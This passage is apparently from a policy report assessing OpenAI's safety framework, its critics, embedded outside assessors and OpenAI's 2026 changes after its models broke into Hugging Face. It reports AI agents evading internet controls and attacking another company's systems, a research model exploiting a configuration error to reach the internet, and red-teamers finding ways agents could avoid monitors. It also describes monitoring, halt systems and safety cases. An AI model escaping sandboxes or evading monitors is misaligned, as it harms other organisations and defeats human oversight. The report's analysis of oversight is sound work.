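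None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI followed the Preparedness Framework, or whether it rated a model correctly in biology or cybersecurity. The pilots concentrate on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. These are sensible priorities after the Hugging Face incident, but they don't address many of the older criticisms of the framework. An Illinois law, SB 315, comes closer to what those critics want. It requires an independent auditor to check every year whether large developers comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks, although the developer still hires the auditor.

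### Talking to employees

Assessors need to talk to staff because much of what employees know is never written down. An employee may know that a monitor often fails, or that nobody reads its alerts. OpenAI restricts whom the assessors may talk to and how they may use what they hear.

Apollo Research may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. The assessors can ask to speak with others. A further rule limits what Apollo Research may publish. Suppose an engineer tells its team that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a weekend:

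1. If the engineer is not on the approved list and contacted the team unprompted, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation.
2. To publish the claim, they need OpenAI to confirm it formally, which the company calls an attestation, or they must establish it independently, for example from a gap in the monitoring records.
3. If OpenAI declines and they find no other evidence, they cannot publish the claim. They may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and explain how this limits their conclusions.

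The third step can reasonably be defended, since office gossip can be wrong and a formal statement gives readers someone to hold responsible. The first step is harder to defend, because an employee is unlikely to report a problem that managers are ignoring if those managers must hear about it first. Assessors are therefore most likely to miss the concerns that employees find risky to raise.

### What the assessors may publish

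Apollo Research plans two public reports, and Transluce plans one. Both can write their own conclusions, and OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information. Apollo Research's terms bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable, which is close to what Charnock and colleagues recommended. But OpenAI may still request the removal of evidence behind a conclusion, so readers could learn that Apollo Research thinks a safeguard is weak without being able to check why.

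Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stricter rule for models that OpenAI uses only internally: Transluce may test them but not publish the results. This is a serious gap, because an unreleased research model carried out most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in, and Transluce could not tell the public if it found a similar danger in an internal model.

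The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. This access to the committee may be the most valuable part of Transluce's agreement, because it lets the committee's part-time directors compare what managers tell them with what Transluce reports, though it helps the public only if the committee acts.

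### Money and conflicts of interest

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers computing costs and lends equipment and office space. This support is hard to avoid when the assessors must work on OpenAI's premises.

According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI remains a possible buyer, which gives Goodfire a reason to avoid embarrassing it. Apollo Research has a weaker tie to OpenAI. The two have worked together on several earlier studies, which gives Apollo's team useful knowledge of the models but may also make it harder for them to judge OpenAI harshly.

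OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among the program's protocols. A cooling-off period bars assessors from taking certain jobs for a time after an assessment. A ban on joining OpenAI protects the public, because assessors who hope for a job there may go easy on it, while a ban on joining a competitor mainly protects OpenAI's secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a cooling-off period could cover both, though they warn that long bans would make it harder to recruit from a small pool of experts. For the same reason, they reject excluding everyone with past ties to an AI company and prefer that assessors disclose and manage such ties.

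OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to vet people who will handle its most sensitive systems, but OpenAI could also use its power to reject individuals to keep out a harsh critic. Transluce intends to report the conditions it worked under, which makes such misuse riskier for OpenAI.

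### Retaliation

OpenAI can't dismiss another organisation's staff, but it could end their access, decline to invite them back, or sue them for revealing confidential information. This is why Charnock and colleagues want a contractual promise not to sue over good-faith work, and protection for assessors who report serious dangers to the authorities. The terms Transluce lists include neither.

Employees have more to lose. About six weeks before it announced the pilots, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR, and two colleagues, for reasons the two sides dispute. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, saw the dismissals as a sign of the danger of letting AI companies police themselves. Koch helps whistleblowers at AI companies, so he was likely to sympathise with the three.

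Employees who remember the case may be careful around assessors, whatever the truth of it. The new contact rules could help in one respect, because approved employees now know that talking to the assessors is part of their job, but other employees will gather from the rules that they should say nothing without permission.

### Whether this is "employee-like" access

Two days after the announcement, NPR reported that many AI safety researchers thought the program fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed really allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that "nobody has access to internal Slack", where staff discuss their work. She thought talking to employees mattered because it reveals an assessor's blind spots.

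Transluce agrees about the label, writing in its own announcement that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. As a participant, Transluce has an interest in the program's success, so it had little reason to understate its access.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects "to deepen these relationships over time" and share what it learns. Ahmad wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both points have some merit, since METR had carried out the first assessment of this kind only eight months earlier and the materials OpenAI agreed to provide are sensitive.

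But the lack of a standard explains less than OpenAI suggests. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for such assessors, had already outlined minimum conditions, and Transluce will use the forum's standard to document its own conditions. Charnock and colleagues had published their detailed recommendations in September. Altman had also set a standard of access like an employee's, which an assessor who may speak only with approved colleagues does not have.

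The demand for access to Slack is the most debatable part of the criticism. Charnock and colleagues include messaging channels in the access they recommend, but acknowledge that these channels mix safety matters with personal information and business secrets. Staff who know that assessors are reading their messages may also move sensitive conversations elsewhere. OpenAI could address most of the criticism by giving assessors access to the channels its safety and monitoring teams use, and by letting any employee contact an assessor confidentially.

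Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots, since nobody had forced OpenAI to hold them, and thought it had chosen credible partners. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. He took this as a sign that the company was retreating from the pledge and hoped he was wrong. After their pilot, OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 with "broader and deeper" access, but they have not settled the details.

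## OpenAI's official replies

OpenAI has replied to many of its critics, but often by describing its safety work in general terms without answering the specific criticism. It seldom denies a factual claim outright. In August 2026 it denied that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, but left out the details that would have shown who was right. Its promises are easier to check, and it has kept several of them.

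### The statement after Leike's resignation

When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, he accused OpenAI of putting products before safety. Silicon Republic reported that he also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that the company should put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models. In a post quoted in Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns*, Altman conceded that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". A day later, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a longer defense, which Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reprinted in full.

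Altman and Brockman said OpenAI had warned the world about the risks of AGI, called early for international governance, and done a great deal of work to release GPT-4 safely. They agreed that the future would be harder than the past and that safety work had to increase with the stakes of each model. They wrote that the company had adopted the Preparedness Framework "to help systematize how we do this".

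Little of this addressed Leike's complaint about priorities and resources, since a company with a good record can still neglect safety. Altman and Brockman did not mention the computing power that Leike said his team lacked, or the team's dissolution, which OpenAI had confirmed the day before, according to Quartz.

In their most specific remark, they wrote that they were not sure when future systems would reach OpenAI's "safety bar for releases", and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". The remark concerned later and more capable systems, so the launch of GPT-4o days earlier, after a single week of tests, doesn't contradict it. But they did not say what the bar was, so readers could not tell whether a later model had met it.

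### The letter to the senators

Two months later, five US senators sent Altman twelve questions about safety and employment practices, in a letter published by Sen. Schatz's office (2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported Kwon's main assurances and a post in which Altman added to them.

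| Question | OpenAI's answer | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI honor its pledge of 20% of its computing power for safety research? | Yes, over several years | None that outsiders can check |
| Will it stop enforcing lifelong bans on criticism? | Yes, except where the agreement binds both sides | Former employees have criticized it openly |
| Will it remove other penalties, such as keeping critics out of share sales? | It had never canceled anyone's vested equity | Does not answer the question |
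| Will it let the US government test its next foundation model before release? | Altman said it was working on an agreement for early access | OpenAI announced an agreement on 29 August 2024 |

The question about share sales mattered because employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when it arranges a sale, called a tender offer. If OpenAI kept a critic out of those sales, the critic would still own the equity but could not easily sell it. Kwon's assurance that OpenAI would never cancel equity was consistent with the company's new policy but did not address this concern.

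Kwon's answer about computing power was partly right. He wrote that the pledge had always applied to safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team", and OpenAI did say in its original announcement in July 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the computing power for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", meaning the control of AI much smarter than people, while Kwon described the purpose as AI safety in general. OpenAI could meet that broader pledge partly with work it would have done anyway, such as teaching ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests.

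The pledge is also easy to misread as a share of all OpenAI's computing power. It covered only 20% of what the company had by July 2023, so its share of the total shrinks as the company grows. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the promised amount would equal 2% of the new total. The senators asked about "20 percent of its computing resources", and Kwon's letter did not clear up the confusion, since Bloomberg described the pledge in much the same way. The pledge runs until July 2027, and outsiders would need usage figures to tell whether OpenAI is on schedule.

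The day after Kwon replied, another senator wrote to Altman about the company's secrecy agreements. The letter cited employees as admitting that OpenAI had "squeezed" and "skirted" its safety protocols for GPT-4o (Grassley, 2024). In the Washington Post's account, the preparedness team's representative called the timing "squeezed" while defending the tests. Grassley's use of this candid remark against OpenAI may help explain why the company's official replies are usually blander.

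### The February 2025 update

OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published ahead of a summit in Paris, reported on the promises the company had made to governments at the earlier summits in Bletchley and Seoul. It answered the general charge that nobody could tell whether OpenAI kept its promises, though it was not a reply to any one critic.

Readers can check much of OpenAI's reply. OpenAI listed its system cards with their dates, named METR and Apollo Research as outside partners, and reported that the American and British AI safety institutes had evaluated o1-preview and o1. It also promised a revised Preparedness Framework "later this year" and published version 2 after two months.

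The list shows that OpenAI published its safety reports, but not whether it published them on time. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, but its system card is dated August. OpenAI released Deep Research, its research agent, to some users before publishing a card, which it promised to do "before we expand access".

OpenAI also described the coming rewrite in mild terms, saying it expected "refinements to our risk thresholds, mitigation strategies, and more". This gave little sign that it was about to drop persuasion altogether or replace the rule that only models scoring "medium" or below after safeguards could be released. OpenAI restated that rule on the same page, though it put the word "currently" in front of it.

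OpenAI did not answer two of the more technical criticisms in the update. It wrote that it verified that safeguards "reduce risk to acceptable levels" before any release, but did not say what level was acceptable. It also mentioned the government tests of o1-preview, but did not address Righetti's objection that OpenAI's own tests could not support the model's rating.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

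In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for this work, with separate people in charge of biology and cybersecurity.

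"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, which had repeated the story that the team was disbanded. Constantin (2026) records in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the spokesperson added that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Those areas are the three Tracked Categories in version 2 of the framework.

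Two outlets responded differently to the same OpenAI statement. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologized for "inaccurate information" and said that, as it understood, the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness, but it did not say how it knew this. At The Next Web, Constantin kept the original article up with the denial in a note above it, pointed out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and admitted that the outlet should have asked OpenAI for comment first.

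| Point | Financial Times | OpenAI's side |
|---|---|---|
| Is the work divided by subject? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the team still exist? | No | Yes |
| Where do the people in charge sit? | In existing teams | Under the head of safety; the statement does not name their teams |
| What changed in July? | OpenAI broke up the team | Only the team's head, as Engadget understood it |

Both sides agree that different people lead the work on different dangers, but they disagree about whether those people and their staff still form one team.

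The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a team. When OpenAI ended its mission alignment team early in 2026, it moved all seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. By that standard, a team is disbanded once its members move to other groups, even if they keep doing similar work. Someone at OpenAI might instead count everyone who works on preparedness under Jain as the team.

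The split also seems to have begun well before July 2026. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson said that different teams handled the capabilities, evaluations and safeguards parts of the preparedness work. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had left his role as head of preparedness a few weeks earlier.

Brockman's description of the restructuring favors the Financial Times's account. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which summarized the Financial Times report, quoted him as saying that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". He was defending a reorganization, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only one manager had left. However, he may have been talking about a wider reshuffle, and Calcalist was relaying his words second-hand.

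OpenAI could settle the matter by saying how many people are on the team, who replaced Scandinaro, and who now writes the Capabilities Reports, but its statement included none of this.

The practical worry, as Constantin put it, is that "no single team now holds the whole picture". A model that is fairly good at both hacking and AI research might be more dangerous than a specialist in either field would conclude alone. Jain and the Safety Advisory Group could both catch this, if they have the time. Neither version of events would breach version 2, which does not require such a team.

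### Five kinds of reply

OpenAI's answers in these and other disputes fall into five kinds, and they differ in how much an outsider can verify.

| Reply | Example | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Denying a fact | It had not disbanded the Preparedness team | Very little without a staff list |
| Reclassifying the case | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model | The model's scores, but not the label |
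| Conceding unclear wording | The clause at issue with GPT-5.3-Codex was ambiguous | The clause itself |
| Pointing to internal process | The board's safety committee was overseeing the Hugging Face review | That the committee exists, but not what it asked for |
| Promising a change | It would publish a revised framework in 2025 | Whether the change came, and when |

OpenAI rarely denies criticism outright, and some of its denials are narrower than they sound. In August 2026 it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Forlini reported. But in its own post that day, OpenAI listed the Hugging Face incident first among the developments that had made the work urgent, and wrote that it had paused some research "immediately following" it. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI had planned stricter standards anyway, but the incident plainly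 affected the timing. When testers complained of short deadlines in 2025, OpenAI defended the balance it had struck and did not deny that testing had become faster.

OpenAI's reply about GPT-4.1 is an example of reclassifying. The company released the model in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model", and the company had promised such reports only for frontier systems. This rule is reasonable if a model adds no dangers beyond those of models OpenAI has already tested. But OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as a clear improvement on GPT-4o in coding and following instructions. OpenAI also decides which models count as frontier, so a critic who disputes a model's scores may still fail to establish that it needs a system card.

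It is more candid to concede that a clause is unclear, and OpenAI did so in the GPT-5.3-Codex case before anyone had publicly accused it. The concession also helped the company by shifting the argument from what OpenAI had done to what it had meant, which only OpenAI could know.

OpenAI's replies about process require the most trust from readers. When Kokotajlo reported in 2024 that nearly half of the AGI safety staff had left, a spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI was "proud of our track record" and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk". In the quoted statement, the spokesperson neither disputed his count nor gave another. OpenAI's appeal to internal experts in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute also required trust, because the experts' reasoning was not public.

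OpenAI kept its promise to revise the framework in 2025, and the government agreement that Altman mentioned in 2024 followed within a month. Two of its other statements set no deadline, so critics cannot say at what point they have gone unmet. In reply to complaints about assessors' access, OpenAI said it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and in August 2026 it promised to "evolve" the framework.

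### Questions OpenAI left open

The most important gap in OpenAI's replies is that it did not tell Nolan in July 2026 whether the models that attacked Hugging Face had reached the Critical threshold. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said in Nolan's article that if the attack did not count, OpenAI needed to explain much more about "how this threshold works".

In a 10 August letter published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), 29 House members asked how OpenAI had classified the models under the framework, at what level, when, and who had made the decision. They also asked whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began, and how OpenAI would meet its duty to guard against misalignment now that its models could clearly work on their own for long periods.

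OpenAI replied on 31 August and referred Casar to its conference presentation, its blog post and the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Casar (2026) called the response insufficient and listed the classification among the questions OpenAI had not answered. He objected that the investigators could examine only 26 June to 13 July, although agents had first got past OpenAI's internet controls on 26 May. He also wrote that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the tests had continued both times. He asked for full answers by 15 September.

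OpenAI had already answered part of the question publicly by rating GPT-5.6 Sol High. Whether and how it classified the unreleased model that did most of the damage is still unknown. OpenAI may have been cautious for legal reasons, because admitting that the model was Critical would have raised the question of why development had not stopped. It may also never have classified the model, since it did not intend to release it. But OpenAI can answer such questions when it chooses. Three days before the House members wrote, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it said it had reached the night before.

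## Whether criticism changed OpenAI's practice

Criticism was clearly the main cause of only one change OpenAI has made since 2023, its 2024 decision to release former employees from agreements that forbade them to criticize it. New laws prompted the Frontier Governance Framework, and most of the 2026 changes followed the Hugging Face breach and the discovery of Astra's hacking abilities. Critics had already proposed several of those changes, but OpenAI adopted them only after something had gone wrong or a rival had acted first.

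### A test for influence

Critics have made so many demands of OpenAI that almost any improvement will match one of them. The case that criticism caused a change is stronger the more of these conditions it meets:

- The criticism came before the change.
- The change matches the criticism in detail.
- OpenAI or someone inside the company acknowledged the link.
- No rival cause, such as a law, an accident or a competitor's move, explains the change as well.

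The third condition is the hardest to meet, and failing to meet it is only weak evidence that criticism had no influence. Companies seldom credit their critics, especially when an admission could help someone who is suing them. Criticism can also influence a company without outsiders seeing it, as when an employee reads a review and makes the same argument in a meeting.

Somebody had made a relevant criticism before each of the nine changes below, so the table covers the other three conditions.

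| Change | Match with the criticism | Acknowledged? | Rival cause | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release from non-disparagement terms, 2024 | Close | Yes | None as strong | Criticism was the main cause |
| Altman leaves the board's safety committee, September 2024 | Close | No | The committee's own review | Criticism probably helped |
| Version 2 covers misaligned models in internal use, April 2025 | Close | Thanks outside experts in general | More capable models | Criticism probably helped |
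| Safety evaluations hub, May 2025 | Partial | No | A general wish to publish more | Possible influence |
| Treating doubt as a crossed threshold, by 2026 | Close | No | Anthropic's example | Possible influence |
| Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Partial | No, credits the law | California and EU rules | Law was the main cause |
| Pause and wider monitoring, August 2026 | Close on monitoring | No, credits events | The breach and Astra | Events were the main cause |
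| Safety-case guidelines, September 2026 | Partial | No | The same events | Events set the timing; critics may have shaped the form |
| Embedded assessors, November 2026 | Partial | No, credits the White House Accord | Anthropic's pledge, government pressure | Mixed causes |

### Changes up to 2025

The non-disparagement case meets all four conditions, since OpenAI dropped the clause and Altman called it embarrassing only after Vox exposed it. The change concerned employment terms, not the Preparedness Framework, but it made later criticism of the framework easier because former testers could speak without risking their savings.

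It is less certain that criticism changed the board committee. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, commentators objected that it consisted of insiders, including Altman, who would be checking their own decisions. Altman left the committee that September. OpenAI attributed the new structure to the committee's own 90-day review and did not credit its critics. The committee gained stronger legal powers a year later through an agreement with California's attorney general.

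Version 1 of the framework contained only one sentence about misaligned models, a gap that version 2 largely filled. In announcing version 2, OpenAI credited its own testing, "insights from external experts, and lessons from the field", and thanked outside researchers without naming any. These people may have been private advisers rather than public critics. Even without criticism, OpenAI would have needed rules about misalignment as its models began to do more work on their own. Version 2 also dropped the promise of outside audits and removed persuasion from the framework, so any influence critics had was limited to some of the changes.

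OpenAI opened its safety evaluations hub in May 2025, a month after releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. The hub is a public web page with results from tests for problems such as harmful content, jailbreaks and hallucinations. Given the timing, the complaints about GPT-4.1 may have had some effect. But the page did not cover OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests under the framework, and it was no substitute for a full report on each model.

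OpenAI also became more cautious about uncertain results. In 2024 Luca Righetti argued that the company could not tell whether o1-preview was below the "high" level for biological risk, and Zach Stein-Perlman later said much the same about o3. By February 2026 OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. The change matches Righetti's argument, but OpenAI may have been following its competitor Anthropic, which had taken the same precaution with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

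### What the law changed

OpenAI said it wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties, but the document gives critics some of what they wanted. When OpenAI rewrote the Preparedness Framework in 2025, its list of changes was incomplete, and readers had to compare the two versions to find the rest. OpenAI promises to publish any material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. It also promises to assess the document at least once a year, and to draw up a plan to correct the problem if it finds that it has not followed the parts written for the EU's code. These promises do not cover the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could again publish an incomplete list of changes to it.

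Some of OpenAI's critics deserve indirect credit here because they had campaigned for SB 53, and they achieved more by persuading legislators than by asking the company.

### The changes of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The company had also isolated its test environments more strictly from the internet and from each other, and it described a new monitoring system:

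1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step.
2. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
3. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of flagging a concern.
4. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

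OpenAI made this monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that the monitors use roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. The Next Web overstated this by calling it "a fifth of the machine". If a monitored model uses 100 units, the monitors use about 20 more, or a sixth of the combined total. The 20% applies only to work that OpenAI monitors.

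#### Why events explain more than criticism

OpenAI's response to the same complaint before the breach is the best evidence about what caused the change. Executives had pressed ahead when two employees warned them about unmonitored tests, and OpenAI had rejected the Midas Project's charge about GPT-5.3-Codex. Within weeks of the breach, the company was monitoring far more of its models' internal work.

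The warnings may still have helped after the breach, since a company that already knows what is missing can fix it faster. No public evidence shows whether they did.

OpenAI named two causes for the slowdown, the breach and the early evidence about Astra, and the dates support that account. Axios reported that Michael Dalton, an OpenAI engineer, said at a security conference in early August that the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Members of Congress sent their questions on 10 August, and Constantin's article shows that the dispute over the Preparedness team broke out only the day before the announcement. The questions and the dispute therefore came too late to have started the slowdown.

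Competition is a poor explanation for the pause, because by pausing OpenAI risked falling behind Anthropic, its main rival. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that Anthropic had argued days earlier, in a 186-page report, that it did not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards.

Pressure from OpenAI's own staff is a more plausible explanation. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of the company's researchers would leave without a pause. Several senior people had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Freedman is an outsider, but hundreds of OpenAI employees had also signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July. Forlini noted that the company's talk of "pacing" echoed the letter. However, the letter called for countries to coordinate,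 while OpenAI slowed down alone.

One recommendation from the Future of Life Institute almost exactly matches a change OpenAI later made. In July 2026 the Institute urged OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model inside the company before such use became widespread. By September OpenAI had introduced a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before broader internal deployment" for Astra, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, did not mention the Institute. An internal model had carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and that explains the new rule at least as well as the Institute's recommendation does.

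The Institute had also asked OpenAI to commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI did tell the US government that it planned to delay Astra, but a White House official described this to Axios as voluntary.

#### Credit for the monitoring

Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October, reported several ways an agent could avoid the monitors. It also reported that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began.

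By 18 August OpenAI required monitoring for those runs. METR published its findings too late to have caused this change, but its researchers could have shared them with the company during their work. The breach had exposed a similar gap at about the same time. Dividing the credit would require knowing when the testers reported each flaw and when OpenAI decided to fix it.

#### Whether the changes lasted

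OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that the run was on hold. A sceptic could have concluded that the slowdown was mostly for show.

OpenAI's response to a later incident, however, was much stricter than before the Hugging Face breach, when, by Representative Greg Casar's account, tests had continued despite two security alerts. After its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra until it could meet its safety standards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports both measures, summarising OpenAI's November overview of its safety practice.

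By November OpenAI also had a system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If Control Room fails, the output of the most capable research models also stops. A model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before public release. These details all come from OpenAI, but they are specific enough for the embedded assessors to check some of them.

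### The safety-case guidelines

On 28 September, eight days into the second pause, OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for frontier training runs. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and investigations of misalignment incidents.

A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that someone can test. An invented case for a training run might claim that the model will not break into another company's systems, and support this with three narrower claims:

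- The model cannot reach the internet. The evidence would be failed attempts by other models to escape from the same environment.
- If it does reach the internet, the monitors will notice. The evidence would be the share of staged escapes that they caught.
- Once they notice, staff or software can stop the model before it does damage. The evidence would be the time taken to halt it in drills.

A configuration error like the one in September would refute the first claim, and the case would then depend on the other two.

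The guidelines partly address an earlier criticism from SaferAI's researchers, who had faulted OpenAI for not showing in advance that its safeguards would keep risk acceptably low. A safety case is a natural way to show this, though the guidelines concern training runs and SaferAI was assessing the whole framework. OpenAI did not credit its critics and attributed the need for such documents to a "new era" in AI. The section on investigating incidents was an obvious response to the summer's events.

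OpenAI's agreement with Transluce includes access to some such documents, so OpenAI has begun to produce them. But it describes the guidelines as initial and is still working on a framework to turn them into rules. It has therefore not yet clearly bound itself to stop a run whose safety case is weak.

### The embedded assessors

The idea of testing models earlier and from inside the company came from outside OpenAI. Apollo Research noted that several people and organisations had already argued that testing a finished model was not enough, and linked to a January 2025 METR article. These critics said that a model can do harm inside a company long before its release, and that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures. OpenAI began to act on this only in the summer of 2026, when it let METR and Redwood Research investigate the breach from inside its offices.

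Altman promised permanent access in response to a similar pledge from Anthropic, as Mowshowitz noted, and OpenAI later tied the pilots to the White House Accord. Competition and government pressure therefore explain the timing better than criticism does, although the idea came from critics.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI cannot have prompted the pilots, which the company announced on the day the state sued. Apollo Research had already written in September that it was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, and the detailed terms must have taken time to negotiate. The state's investigation was under way well before the suit and could have added to the pressure.

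The lawsuit also casts doubt on how open OpenAI had become. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reported that California accuses the company of withholding "the full universe of incidents" from investigators. OpenAI had said in September that it was developing a way to report serious misalignment incidents, and by November employees could flag incidents for possible publication. If the accusation is true, OpenAI was keeping relevant facts from the authorities while it built a system for public disclosure.

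The pilots met critics' demands in form but much less in substance. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo Research's project. Researchers at the group Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

OpenAI did change its public policy position on independent assessment. In September Lehane endorsed four California bills, including one to designate qualified organisations to assess AI risks and one to set standards for AI auditors. He wrote that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four and had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities". He did not credit the critics for the change, though he conceded that AI laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks", which is close to what OpenAI's critics had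 complained about.

### The planned rewrite

The most important test of the critics' influence will be how OpenAI revises the Preparedness Framework. In August it promised to "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together "across training and deployment". This would address a weakness in version 2, which mainly governs release decisions, whereas the worst incident so far happened during a test. OpenAI also said it intended to involve outside organisations as its approach developed.

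More than three months later, OpenAI had not published a new version and was still using its existing categories. In November, according to EconoTimes, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in AI self-improvement, Critical in cybersecurity, and High in biology and chemistry.

OpenAI is also working on the frameworks for safety cases and incident reporting. It is unclear whether these will become part of the Preparedness Framework or of the legal document, where California could enforce them more easily.

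### Demands that OpenAI has not met

OpenAI has accepted expensive technical safeguards more readily than limits on its leaders' discretion. As far as its public documents show, it had still not met the demands below in early December 2026.

| Demand | Made by | Closest provision in the latest documents |
|---|---|---|
| A stated risk tolerance | SaferAI | OpenAI estimates the probability of harm for three risks but publishes no limit |
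| A binding veto for safety advisers | Mowshowitz, Future of Life Institute | Leaders may still reject the advisers' recommendations |
| Internal audit | SaferAI | Legal and compliance reviews, and a yearly assessment |
| Outside audits of compliance with the framework | SaferAI | Outside experts "may" advise; the embedded assessors have other tasks |
| Published pass marks for dangerous-capability tests | Stein-Perlman | OpenAI sets scores in advance but does not promise to publish them |
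| A threshold for persuasion | Mowshowitz | The legal document covers manipulation but sets no tiers |
| A general standard for safeguards at Critical | Not For Private Gain | Descriptions of the safeguards used for Astra |

OpenAI now seems to want others to help decide how much risk to tolerate. Lehane called for shared standards on when development "should slow or stop" and wrote that meeting certain safety bars should take priority over faster progress. He did not propose a figure for the limit.

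The Safety Advisory Group's role has hardly changed, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps version 2's rules on who decides. Disagreements about whether to disclose an incident now go to the group, EconoTimes reported. This small new role does not let it stop a release, which the board's safety committee can do.

OpenAI has come closest to meeting the demand for internal audit. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it promises "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" to make sure that its staff follow the document. These reviews could catch a missed step. But the company's lawyers, who play a leading part in them, must also defend it against claims that it broke its own rules, so they have a reason to be careful about recording a breach. An internal auditor would report to the board. OpenAI may have an internal audit unit that it has not described, but outsiders could not rely on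 it.

The same document shows that OpenAI accepts outside audits of its information security under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used standards that business customers often ask suppliers to meet. Few customers ask for a similar audit of the Preparedness Framework. Legislation may lead to one, and OpenAI has backed Illinois's SB 315, which calls for yearly outside audits.
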